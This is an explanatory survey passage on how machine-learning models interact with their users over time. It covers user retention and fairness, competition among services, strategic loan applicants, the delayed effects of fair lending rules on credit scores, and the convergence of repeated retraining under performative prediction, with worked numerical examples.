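Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea by having people use a system that suggests the next word. Their data were 366,361 tweets, labelled by estimated dialect as African-American English or Standard American English. They set the share of African-American English in the training data to 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%, and trained one ordinary and one robust model on each mix. The models were very simple and guessed each word from the one before it.

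They then collected 1,000 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect, using an on-screen keyboard that showed suggestions from one of the models, and then said whether they would use such suggestions in their own writing. A "yes" counted as staying. The researchers used these answers to estimate retention for every possible mix of dialects and simulated the later rounds, because a live service would have cost too much.

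For the minority dialect, robust training raised retention from 70% to 85% and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. Scores for the standard dialect fell slightly. If those two retention rates stayed constant, the number of minority-dialect users would level off at 6.7 times the number who join each round, instead of 3.3 times.

This is probably the best-known experiment on the subject, but it measured less than a summary might suggest. The researchers assigned the dialects, so a worker who retyped African-American English didn't necessarily speak it. Workers gave up nothing by answering "yes" on the survey. The satisfaction score came from a question about how happy they were with the paid task, which also involved clicking letters with a mouse. Their comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, and the training loss doesn't account for that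 preference.

### Equalising what makes people leave

An operator who does know the groups could impose a fairness rule instead. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) studied how such rules affect group sizes over time. In their model, the operator accepts everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, which may differ between two groups, and minimises total error subject to the fairness rule. Users leave at a rate that depends on their group's error, and newcomers arrive at a constant rate.

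They compared four rules, which required the two groups to have the same threshold, false-positive rate, acceptance rate or error rate. Under the first three, once one group's share of users starts to grow, it keeps growing. In simulations, the system often ended up with mostly one group, even when the other had more newcomers.

Fairness rules can have this effect when they link the two groups' thresholds. Without any rule, each group would get the threshold that suits it best, regardless of group sizes. Linking the thresholds forces a compromise between them, and an operator who minimises total error will favour the larger group.

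If the error rates are equal, both groups lose users at the same rate, so they stay in the same proportions as their newcomers. But if one group is harder to classify, the operator can equalise the rates only by making more mistakes on the other group. That group then loses users it could have kept, and this loss isn't visible in the proportions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule should equalise whatever drives people away. A patient may stop using a diagnostic tool because it is often wrong, so the rule would equalise error rates. But a loan applicant may leave because of a refusal, even a correct one, so in that case the rule would equalise acceptance rates.

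These methods all treat each round separately. In *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2023) instead plan a whole sequence of models, aiming for every member of every group to take part eventually. They use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a tool from control theory. Their method first runs an approximate model of retention forward to predict how many people will take part in each round. It then works backwards from the last round to calculate how much a change in participation at each point would affect the result, and adjusts each round's model accordingly. The resulting models may have a somewhat higher error for the majority in the current round if this keeps enough of the minority for later rounds.

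They tested this in simulations where users usually left after a single wrong prediction. Initially, 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority took part. The table shows the minority's final participation.

| Data | Ordinary training | Robust optimisation | Planned sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clusters | 32.3% | 27.5% | 92.0% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 29.2% | 29.1% | 31.8% |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 27.1% | 18.4% | 27.4% |

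Planning helped enormously on the synthetic data and hardly at all on the two real datasets. Robust optimisation did no better than ordinary training on any dataset and much worse on COMPAS, which appears to conflict with the results of Hashimoto and colleagues. Chen and colleagues let a group attract newcomers in proportion to its current participation, so a group that shrinks also recruits less, while Hashimoto and colleagues gave every group a steady supply of newcomers. This difference may affect the results, so relying on either method would be premature without knowing which assumption better fits a given service.

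### When people can switch to another service

Many people who give up on one service start using a competitor. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, model a population of several groups that divide their time among several services. Group i makes up a share βᵢ of the population and spends a share αᵢⱼ of its time on service j. After each round, it shifts towards the services that work better for it:

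new αᵢⱼ ∝ αᵢⱼ · exp(−γ Rᵢ(θⱼ)).

Here Rᵢ(θⱼ) is the group's average loss at service j, γ sets how fast people react, and ∝ means that the shares are rescaled to add up to one. Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights. Each service uses gradient descent, changing its parameters a little in the direction that lowers the average loss on its present users. This update doesn't use information about which groups the users belong to or account for how they will react.

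The quantity that makes sense of these dynamics is the total risk, the average loss across the whole population:

total risk = Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ αᵢⱼ Rᵢ(θⱼ).

Total loss falls when a group moves to a service that works better for it, or when a service improves for its current users, provided that only the users or only the models change at each step. These steps lower the total until it reaches a local minimum, even though nobody is trying to lower it. A single group's loss can still rise for a while, for instance when its service adapts to other users.

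Dean and colleagues prove that in a stable equilibrium each group normally uses only one service. Suppose a group divides its time equally between two services with different models. If one becomes slightly better for the group, the group spends more time on it, and the service improves further by training on the extra data. A split can last only if both services give the group the lowest loss that any model could, and tiny changes in the data would break this condition. Groups settle on one service because, once each service has trained fully on its users, the total risk is a concave function of the shares of time each group gives each service. A concave function has its lowest points at the corners of its domain, where every share is 0 or 1.

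An example adapted from Dean and colleagues shows which assignments last. Three equally large groups need the numbers 0, 1 and 10, the loss is again squared distance, and each of two services settles on the mean of its users. The assignment lasts if the groups at 0 and 1 share a service, whose model is then 0.5, and the group at 10 has the other service to itself. The total risk is then 0.17. If instead the groups at 1 and 10 share a service, its model is 5.5, and the group at 1 leaves because it would be much better off at the other service, whose model is 0.

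| Groups that share a service | Total risk, equal groups | Stable? | Total risk, groups of 47.5%, 47.5% and 5% | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.17 | Yes | 0.24 | Yes |
| 1 and 10 | 13.5 | No | 3.66 | Yes |
| 0 and 10 | 16.7 | No | 4.52 | No |

The right-hand side of the table shows that groups and services can get stuck in a poor arrangement. When the group at 10 is only 5% of the population, it has little effect on the model it shares with the group at 1, and that model settles at 1.86. The group at 1 stays because its loss there is 0.73, compared with 1 at the other service. The group at 10 also stays, despite a loss of 66, because its loss at the other service would be even higher. No group can reduce its loss by moving, and no service can reduce its loss by changing its model, even though the total risk is about 15 times the minimum.

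This bad assignment survives only while the group at 10 is less than an eighth of the size of the group at 1. A larger group at 10 would pull the shared model above 2, the group at 1 would leave, and the group at 10 would get a service of its own. Finding the best assignment is a version of k-means clustering, which sorts points around a given number of centres. This problem is computationally hard in general, so there is no reason to expect services and users who look only one step ahead to solve it.

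Adding services can lower the total risk. With equal groups, a single service would end up at 3.67, for a total risk of 20.2. Two services can reduce this to 0.17, and three can reduce it to zero. Dean and colleagues prove more generally that if a service splits into two identical halves and any of its groups could do better with a different model, the resulting situation is unstable, and a small disturbance leads to a lower total risk. In the bad assignment above, splitting the service shared by the groups at 1 and 10 would let each have its own model. Splitting the other service would change nothing, since its only group already has a loss of zero.

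In a simulation with 50 groups, the total risk fell as the number of services grew from 2 to 50, but some groups had a higher loss after a new service joined. In another simulation, based on census data from California, three services predicted commuting times for six racial groups, and each group ended up with a single service. Dean and colleagues note that such segregation may be harmful even if predictions improve.

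Low total risk is also a poor guide to how well each model would serve people who don't use it. In the equal-sized example, the service at 10 is perfect for its own users, but its average loss over the whole population would be 60, three times that of a single service for everyone. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) calls this the overspecialization trap. In its model, people choose their favourite service with probability τ, from habit or loyalty, and the most accurate one otherwise. If τ is at least one half, a service can end up arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole even though a good model exists. It gets no data from the people it would need to learn from, because it serves them too badly to attract them. This matters when a competitor closes, or when people can't easily switch.

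Narang and colleagues suggest that a service could learn about missing users from its rivals. It would send sample cases to other services and train partly on their predictions, much as developers train language models on the output of other models. In a simulation with census records from Alabama, this raised one service's accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to 78%, about one point below a model trained on everyone. As few as 50 sample cases produced most of the gain. But the service must identify a market leader or a set of mostly good rivals, or know which service each kind of user prefers. The preferences in these experiments came from a clustering algorithm, not from real customers.

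### People who want a favourable decision

Unlike the users discussed so far, some users benefit from inaccurate predictions. For example, an applicant who is unlikely to repay a loan would prefer a lender who predicts that they will. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) studies users who can't change their own data but can choose a service that accepts them. Total risk no longer has to fall at every step, because some users gain from the errors that services try to remove.

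Their simplest example has two lenders and five applicants with two features each. Two good applicants are at (1, 1), and three bad ones are at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Lender A approves anyone whose first feature is positive, and lender B approves anyone whose second feature is positive. Both approve the good applicants. The bad applicant at (1, −1) goes to A, and the one at (−1, 1) goes to B. The one at (−1, −1) gets no offers and goes to neither lender.

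Each lender now retrains on the applicants it has just seen. Lender A has to tell (1, 1) from (1, −1), so it switches to the second feature. Lender B has to tell (1, 1) from (−1, 1), so it switches to the first. The lenders have now swapped rules, so the two bad applicants swap lenders, and the cycle repeats forever. The general conditions under which retraining converges don't apply here, because a small change in a rule can move a whole group of applicants at once.

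A lender that also keeps its old data escapes the cycle, because after two rounds it has seen both bad applicants and requires both features to be positive. Shekhtman and Dean prove that if a perfect rule exists and every service gives some weight to past observations, then after a finite number of rounds all services classify their users correctly and the bad applicants leave. In a simulation with five banks and a dataset of real and forged banknotes, the system settled after four rounds when the banks used past data, but two banks kept oscillating when they did not.

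The assumption that a perfect rule exists is strong. To satisfy it in a test on bank-account fraud, the researchers had to remove the cases that their classifier got wrong. Real lenders can't remove such cases, and the paper leaves open what happens when no rule perfectly separates good applicants from bad ones.

### How strongly do errors drive people away?

Every result above depends on a retention function, and few researchers have measured one in the field. The clearest evidence comes from *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019), which reports an experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. According to VoxEU's *Why do we apologise?*, a column by the researchers, riders who arrived later than promised went on to spend 5–10% less than comparable riders. Ho told the radio station KAZU that after the most extreme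 delays there was about a 5% chance that the customer never came back. An apology with a coupon was the most effective remedy, so an operator can influence retention without improving its predictions.

These effects are far weaker than in the worked example, where 63% of users left every round, but a weak response can still be destabilising. Suppose retention in that example were exp(−0.05 × loss), so that about 5% of users leave each round at the equal split. The gap would still grow by about 4.6% a round. If another 20% left each round for reasons unrelated to errors, and evenly mixed newcomers replaced them, the gap would instead shrink by about 16% a round. Whether the gap keeps growing therefore depends on how departures caused by errors compare with ordinary turnover, so measuring only the departures caused by errors isn't enough to predict it.

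There is even less evidence for AI assistants. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how much people would pay to use a diagram-generating tool after seeing it fail. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Mistakes on easy tasks didn't lower the bids more than mistakes on hard ones. The falling bids are consistent with a falling retention function, but they don't measure whether people leave.

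Turnover among users of language models is high. *State of AI* (2026) studied usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models. Most groups of new users shrank rapidly, but a few early groups stayed with the first model that solved their problem. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and later returned, which a simple retention function doesn't allow for. The study didn't measure how errors affected whether users stayed, left or returned. High turnover would tend to weaken the loop if the newcomers were evenly mixed.

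Language models perform worse in languages with little text online, and *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) says this probably affects who adopts them. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, compared usage in 147 countries and economies. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, it estimated that the share of people using AI was about 20% lower where languages with little online text predominate. The researchers suspect poor performance is the reason. However, the comparison can't separate people who tried an assistant and gave up from people who never tried one, and countries may differ in ways the adjustments miss.

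## Can a lending rule meant to help a group lower its credit scores?

Zhang and colleagues found that a fairness rule can change how many people from a group keep using a service. A fairness rule for lending can also change people's credit scores, because repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. If a rule makes a bank lend more to a disadvantaged group, some members will build a credit record, but others will default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when the harm from defaults outweighs the benefit from repayments.

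### One round of lending

Let π(x) be the share of a group's members who have credit score x, and let τ(x) be the probability that the bank lends to an applicant with that score. The borrower repays with probability ρ(x). The bank gains u₊ from a repaid loan, and its result from a default is u₋, a negative number. Its expected gain from a loan is therefore

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)).

The expected change in the borrower's score has the same form, where c₊ is the rise after repayment and c₋ the (negative) change after default:

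Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

The group's mean score changes by the sum of these expected changes, weighted by how many people have each score and how likely they are to get a loan:

Δμ = Σₓ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x).

People the bank refuses add nothing to this sum, because in the model a refusal doesn't change their score. Liu and colleagues say that a policy causes active harm to a group if Δμ is negative, and relative harm if Δμ is lower than it would be if the bank simply maximised profit.

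Suppose repayment raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, and the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Group A's scores fall into three bands.

| Share of group A | Chance of repayment | Bank's expected gain per loan | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 30% | 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 0.4 | −2 | −60 |

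A loan is profitable if the borrower's chance of repaying is above 80%, but it raises the borrower's expected score if that chance is above two thirds. The middle band falls between the two, so loans to its members would raise their scores slightly, on average, but lose the bank money.

A bank that maximises profit lends only to the top 20%, which raises the group's mean score by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points. Lending to the middle band as well adds 0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25 points, for the largest possible gain of 12.75. Every further percentage point of lending goes to the bottom band and lowers the mean by 0.6 points. The gain falls to zero when the bank lends to 71.25% of the group, and lending to everyone leaves the mean 17.25 points below where it started.

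Liu and colleagues plot the mean change in credit score against the lending rate and call the graph the outcome curve. Its slope at any point is the expected change in score for the next borrower in line. A bank that lends more has to accept lower scores, so the slope keeps falling, and the curve rises to a single peak and then declines. For group A, lending rates between 20% and 53.75% raise the mean score more than profit maximisation does. Rates between 53.75% and 71.25% still raise it, but by less than profit maximisation does, and higher rates cause active harm by lowering it.

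The curve assumes that the bank lends to the highest scorers first. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any given lending rate, this maximizes both the bank's profit and the group's mean score, provided that u and Δ both rise with the score.

### Two fairness rules and a second group

Liu and colleagues compare profit maximisation with two fairness rules. Under equal lending rates, also called demographic parity, the bank must lend to the same share of each group. Under equal true positive rates, also called equality of opportunity, it must lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. In both cases it makes as much profit as the rule allows.

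Suppose a second group, B, has the same repayment rates as A, but 80% of its members are in the top band, 15% in the middle and 5% at the bottom. Without a rule, the bank lends to 80% of B and 20% of A. Whether a rule raises or lowers the bank's lending depends on how large the groups are.

| Policy | A is 10% of applicants | A is 15% | A is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Lends to 20% of A: +10.5 | 20%: +10.5 | 20%: +10.5 |
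| Equal lending rates | 80%: −5.25 | 80%: −5.25 | 50%: +12.75 |
| Equal true positive rates | 78%: −4.2 | 50%: +12.75 | 50%: +12.75 |

To equalise lending rates, the bank can lend more to A or less to B, and it chooses whichever costs less. Once it lends to half of each group, additional loans lose 2 each on average in A and earn 0.5 each in B. If B is more than four times as large as A, raising the common rate is still profitable, so the bank continues until it lends to 80% of both groups. The members of A then default so often that their mean score falls. If A is 30% of the applicants, the same rule stops the bank at 50%, which happens to be the best rate for A, but B is worse off because its lending rate drops from 80% to 50%.

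Requiring equal true positive rates does less harm here. Many people in A's bottom band wouldn't repay, so the bank can reach the required share of repayers while lending to less of the group. When A is 15% of applicants, the bank lends to half of A and 62% of B, so about 66% of the people who would repay in each group get loans. But the rule still causes active harm when A is 10% of applicants.

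### What is proved in general

In this model, profit maximisation never lowers a group's mean score if every loan with a positive expected profit is also expected to raise the borrower's score. Under the formulas above, this requires the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from a repayment to be larger for the bank than for the borrower. In the example, a default costs the bank four times what a repayment earns, and lowers the borrower's score by twice as much as a repayment raises it. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a bank can lose the whole amount it lent but earns only interest.

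The assumption doesn't hold for every lender. A lender might gain 1 from a repaid loan and lose only 0.5 on a default, perhaps because it charges very high interest or holds collateral. It would then profit on average by lending to anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of repaying. It would lend to all of group A, and the group's mean score would fall by 17.25 points even without a fairness rule.

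Liu and colleagues prove that each fairness rule can help the disadvantaged group more than profit maximisation does, or can cause relative or active harm, depending on the scores and group sizes. Neither rule is always better than the other. In one special case, the two groups' score distributions differ only by a shift, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. Under a further condition, equal true positive rates then raise the disadvantaged group's mean score whenever equal lending rates do, and also for some group sizes at which equal lending rates lower it.

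Requiring equal true positive rates can also make the bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. Suppose 30% of one group repay with probability 0.9 and the other 70% with probability 0.05. A second group of equal size is split evenly between people who repay with probability 0.9 and 0.7. With the same gains and losses as before, a profit-maximising bank lends to 30% of the first group and 50% of the second. Most of the first group's repayers are in its top band, so 89% of its repayers get loans, compared with 56% of the second group's. The most profitable way to equalise these rates is to cut lending in the first group to 19%, which raises its mean score by 10 points instead of 15.75. Requiring equal lending rates can't reduce lending to a group whose lending rate starts out lower.

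The example so far assumes that the bank knows everyone's true score. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends too little to that group under both profit maximisation and equal lending rates. Liu and colleagues prove the same for equal true positive rates under an extra condition on the errors. Suppose half of A's top band have records that put them in the middle band. A profit-maximising bank then lends to only 10% of A, and A's mean score rises by 5.25 points. Any lending rate between 10% and 62.5% would be an improvement, compared with 20% to 53.75% when the bank knew the true scores. The case for a fairness rule is stronger when the bank underestimates the scores of the group the rule protects.

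### Credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ran from 300 to 850. From these records, they estimated the distribution of scores and the repayment rate at each score, separately for Black and non-Hispanic white people, and set the groups' shares of the population to 18% and 82%. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150.

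When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal lending rates for the Black and white groups lowered the Black group's mean credit score. Requiring equal true positive rates did not, and its effect on the group was close to that of profit maximisation. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered the mean. The bank then needs a repayment chance of about 91% to break even, so it lends less to everyone, and matching the white group's lending rate means lending to fewer people who will default.

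The harm from equal lending rates thus appeared in one of two plausible settings for the bank's costs. Nobody tracked how loans changed these people's scores, so the experiment shows that harm is possible with realistic starting scores, not that any fairness rule has caused it.

### The cost of a refusal

The assumption that a refusal does no harm favours policies that refuse many people. Liu and colleagues reply that a rejected credit application lowers a score only a little compared with a default, and that lost opportunities still appear in the model as a growing gap between groups. They also show how to add harm from refusals to the model, which can move the peak of the outcome curve. They prove that their results still hold if the benefit of a loan over a refusal rises with the score and if maximising profit still doesn't lower the group's mean score.

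That second condition can easily fail. Suppose each refusal lowers the applicant's score by 50 points. Under profit maximisation, the bank refuses 80% of group A, so the group's mean score changes by 10.5 − 0.8 × 50 = −29.5 points. If equal lending rates make the bank lend to 80%, the change is −5.25 − 0.2 × 50 = −15.25 points. The fairness rule that looked harmful now lowers the mean about half as much as profit maximisation does. The two policies have the same effect on the mean when a refusal lowers a score by 26.25 points.

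Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, simulate 500,000 applicants based on the same credit data, with a 50-point penalty for being rejected. That penalty is large for the direct effect of a rejected application, but it may be reasonable if it stands for everything a person loses by not getting a loan. The lender's objective combines its own loss with a measure of unfairness, and the weight on fairness varies from 0 to 1. They evaluate each policy on the scores that result from using it.

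When fairness meant reducing the worse-off group's refusal rate, for every weight below about 0.19 there was a higher weight that was at least as good for both the lender and the applicants, and strictly better for one of them. At a weight of about 0.19, the score needed by Black applicants had dropped from about 655 to 580, while the score needed by white applicants hadn't changed. The lender benefits because lending to a borrower at its break-even point costs it nothing on average. If that borrower repays, they come back as a more profitable customer, and if they default, the lender can refuse them next time. However, the comparison includes only the lender's results after scores have changed, not its losses on the additional loans in the first round.

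The result was different when fairness meant equal refusal rates for the two groups. The lender then also raised its standard for white applicants, who were 88% of the population, and its loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's accuracy can improve because applicants are worse off. In an extreme version of the simulation, repaying a loan did not raise an applicant's score, while defaulting still lowered it by 150 points. Giving fairness a small weight led to more loans, more defaults and lower scores for Black applicants. Accuracy rose because the lender then correctly refused many of those applicants.

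Refused applicants may also stop applying. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates lending in which repeated unjust refusals drive people to opt out. When the lender follows no fairness rule, fairness seems to improve, but only because disadvantaged applicants have left.

### Many rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues deliberately stop after one round because, they argue, institutions usually evaluate and redesign their systems after some fixed period, and over longer periods changes in the wider economy may matter more than lending decisions.

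D'Amour and colleagues (2020) extended the lending model to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static*, using software they built for the purpose, *ML-fairness-gym*. Srinivasan (2020) describes the results. In each round, applicants arrived with credit scores, the bank applied its thresholds, borrowers repaid or defaulted at random according to their probability of repayment, and their scores changed before they could apply again. One simulated bank maximised profit, and another maximised profit while keeping true positive rates equal across groups.

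Over 100 rounds, the second bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, and the gap between the two groups' credit scores grew wider than under the first bank. Equal true positive rates compared better in the one-round calculation with the 2003 scores, where they did about as well as profit maximisation. But the second bank also gave the disadvantaged group many more loans. Srinivasan concludes that the rule could be better or worse for the group, depending on whether one measures welfare by access to loans or by credit scores. The one-round model defines welfare by credit scores, so a person who used a loan to get through a medical emergency and then defaulted counts purely as a loss of 150 points.

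The simulation also showed that a bank can satisfy the rule in every round but break it overall. Suppose the bank lends to 50% of the applicants who would repay in the first round and 90% in the second, in both groups. If one group has 100 such applicants in the first round and 300 in the second, 320 of its 400 get loans, or 80%. If the other group has 300 and then 100, 240 of its 400 get loans, or 60%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

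*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer simulation in which people also apply less often if the lender keeps refusing their group. It compares rules about lending decisions with rules about later wealth. When the lender had to equalise true positive rates across groups, it met the requirement early and then behaved much like a profit maximiser. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender was instead penalised for the wealth gap between groups, the gap closed, nearly everyone got a loan, and the lender earned about two thirds of the maximum profit.

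These results favour rules about outcomes, but the simulation makes generous lending look safer than it is. Borrowers in the simulation gain wealth when they repay and lose none when they default, so a loan can't leave a borrower worse off, which is the harm that concerned Liu and colleagues.

### When nobody knows how a loan will change a score

A bank that knew Δ(x) wouldn't need either fairness rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could raise the disadvantaged group's mean score as far as possible while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. It would lend to the highest scorers first and continue down the scores until it reached the peak of the outcome curve or ran out of budget. In the example, each additional loan to A's middle band loses 0.5 on average. If the bank were willing to give up 0.05 per member of the group, it could lend to 30% of the group instead of 20%, and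 the mean score would rise by 11.25 points instead of 10.5. The calculation doesn't involve group B, so the bank can't be pushed past the peak as it was under equal lending rates. But if its estimate of Δ is wrong, it may make too many or too few loans.

A randomised study of American borrowers suggests that Δ is hard to estimate from a score alone. The study, funded by the US consumer-finance regulator CFPB, tested a credit-builder loan, in which borrowers make the payments before receiving the money. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product on Credit Scores*, the loan had no effect on scores on average. Scores rose by 15 points after six months and 13 after twelve for people with little existing borrowing, but fell by 17 and 15 points for people with a lot. Burke and colleagues (2022), in *Credit building or credit crumbling?*, attribute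 the falls to missed payments on existing loans, which suggests that the new payments overstretched these borrowers.

This product differs from an ordinary loan, so the figures can't replace the +75 and −150 in the model. But they support the model's central idea that the same loan can help some people and harm others. They also suggest that the effect depends on how much a person already owes, which may differ between two people with the same score.

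Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, propose a method called ELF that doesn't need a formula for Δ. Instead, it needs past records that include a later outcome for each person, such as their savings rate two years after the decision. The user chooses a fairness requirement, for instance that the average later outcome in a disadvantaged group must be no worse than under the current model, and an acceptable risk of breaking it, δ. ELF then works as follows:

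1. It divides the records into two parts and uses the first to find a candidate model that is accurate and seems likely to meet the requirement.
2. On the second part, it estimates what the later outcomes would have been under the candidate. It multiplies each recorded outcome by the candidate's probability of making the recorded decision, divided by the old model's probability of making it. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 25% of the time and the candidate would do so 50% of the time, the outcomes of those approved count double.
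3. It computes a cautious bound on how far the candidate could fall short of the requirement. If the candidate passes even by this bound, ELF returns it. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

ELF returns a model that breaks the requirement with probability at most δ, whatever the true relation between decisions and later outcomes. If an acceptable model exists, the chance that ELF finds one approaches 100% as the number of records grows, under some further technical conditions.

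The weighting in the second step works like the correction Ensign and colleagues applied to patrols, and it too fails for decisions that had no chance of occurring before, such as loans to applicants the old model always refused. The guarantee also requires that conditions haven't changed since the bank collected the records. Weber and colleagues admit that this is awkward for a method whose data take years to arrive. Finally, the effect of a decision on one person must not depend on which model made it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where, for example, applicants give up because they hear that the new model refuses people like them.

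Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in the American foster-care system, with a model that predicted whether they would find a full-time job. The features came from real records, but the researchers resampled the job labels and generated the later outcomes from a formula. They required that outcomes not get worse for either Black or white youths, with δ set to 10% for each. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke the requirement, while every model from the standard fairness methods failed for at least one group. Those methods don't use the later outcomes, so the comparison mostly confirms that ordinary fairness rules don't happen to protect those outcomes. ELF was less accurate with 1,000 records, at 83% compared with over 90%, but the difference shrank with more data. With 4,096 records, it returned a model 91% of the time.

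*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes another approach, which also accounts for the missing repayment records of refused applicants. In a simulation with ten credit scores, it was as fair as a method given every outcome.

Real data that could settle these disagreements is scarce. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) starts from American mortgage data but simulates the effects of policies. Palit and colleagues know of no standard dataset that records repeated decisions under different lending rules, since credit datasets are usually snapshots taken under a single rule.

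## Does repeated retraining settle, and is the result a good one?

When an operator retrains a model that has changed its own data, the new model changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues worked out under what conditions this cycle settles and how good the final model is.

Suppose a video platform predicts how many minutes a week its users will spend on a series, and promotes the series more when the prediction, θ, is higher. Without promotion, users would watch for 10 minutes on average. Each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing, so the average is 10 + 0.5θ. The loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual viewing time, so retraining sets θ to the average of the latest data. If the platform starts by predicting 0, users average 10 minutes, and the retrained model predicts 10. The average then rises to 15, and the next models predict 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The predictions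 approach 20, with the gap halving each time. At 20 the prediction equals the average, so retraining no longer changes the model.

If each predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes of viewing, the same procedure gives 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and never settles. The slope can also be negative, as when an app predicts that a road will be fast and drivers crowd onto it, slowing traffic. With a slope of −0.5, the predictions are 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, alternating above and below 6.67 as they approach it. With a slope below −1, the swings grow with each retraining.

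### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its expected loss on the data it produces, which they call performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the loss, Z is a data point and D is the distribution map. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A stable model θₛ has the lowest loss on its own data:

E[ℓ(Z; θₛ)] ≤ E[ℓ(Z; θ)] for every θ, where Z is drawn from D(θₛ) on both sides.

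An operator can test whether the current model is stable by comparing it with every alternative on the data the current model produced. Testing whether it is optimal also requires the data that each alternative would produce if deployed.

### Why retraining contracts

The main theorem uses three numbers.

- **Sensitivity, ε**, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance r apart, their data distributions are at most εr apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work (mass times distance) that would reshape one heap of probability into the other. In the series example, one more predicted minute shifts everyone's viewing by half a minute, so ε is 0.5. For a traffic app, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, suggest thinking of ε as proportional to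 the number of users.
- **Strong convexity, γ**, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.
- **Smoothness, β**, limits how much the gradient of the loss (its slope in each parameter) changes when a data point moves by one unit.

For squared loss in the series example, β and γ are both 2. For any two models θ and φ, let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that retraining returns on the data from θ and φ, respectively.

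1. On φ's data, the average gradient at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) minimises the loss there.
2. Replace φ's data with θ's. The data move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, and each unit of movement changes the gradient by at most β. The average gradient at G(φ) is therefore now at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
3. On θ's data the minimum is at G(θ). Strong convexity makes the gradient at any other point at least γ times that point's distance from the minimum, so γ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

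Dividing by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that exactly one stable model exists and that retraining converges to it from any starting point, with the distance shrinking by at least the factor εβ/γ each round. If the best model lies at the edge of the permitted range, the gradient of the loss there needn't be zero, and the proof needs a small change. Reducing the distance by a factor of about 1,000 takes ten rounds when εβ/γ is 0.5, but nearly 700 when it is 0.99.

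Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. The need for strong convexity is the most surprising, because without it retraining can fail even when the model barely affects the data. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y is 0.01θ. The loss is lowest at θ = −1 when y is positive and at θ = 1 when y is negative. Unless it starts at exactly 0, retraining therefore flips between −1 and 1 forever.

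Stable models exist under weaker conditions, namely a convex, continuous loss, a bounded range of parameters and any finite ε. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. That makes it at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

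### A stable model can be a bad one

Suppose that promotion also draws in less committed viewers, so that the standard deviation of viewing time is 1 + 0.1θ. The average is still 10 + 0.5θ, and the performative risk is the squared error of the average plus the variance:

PR(θ) = (10 − 0.5θ)² + (1 + 0.1θ)².

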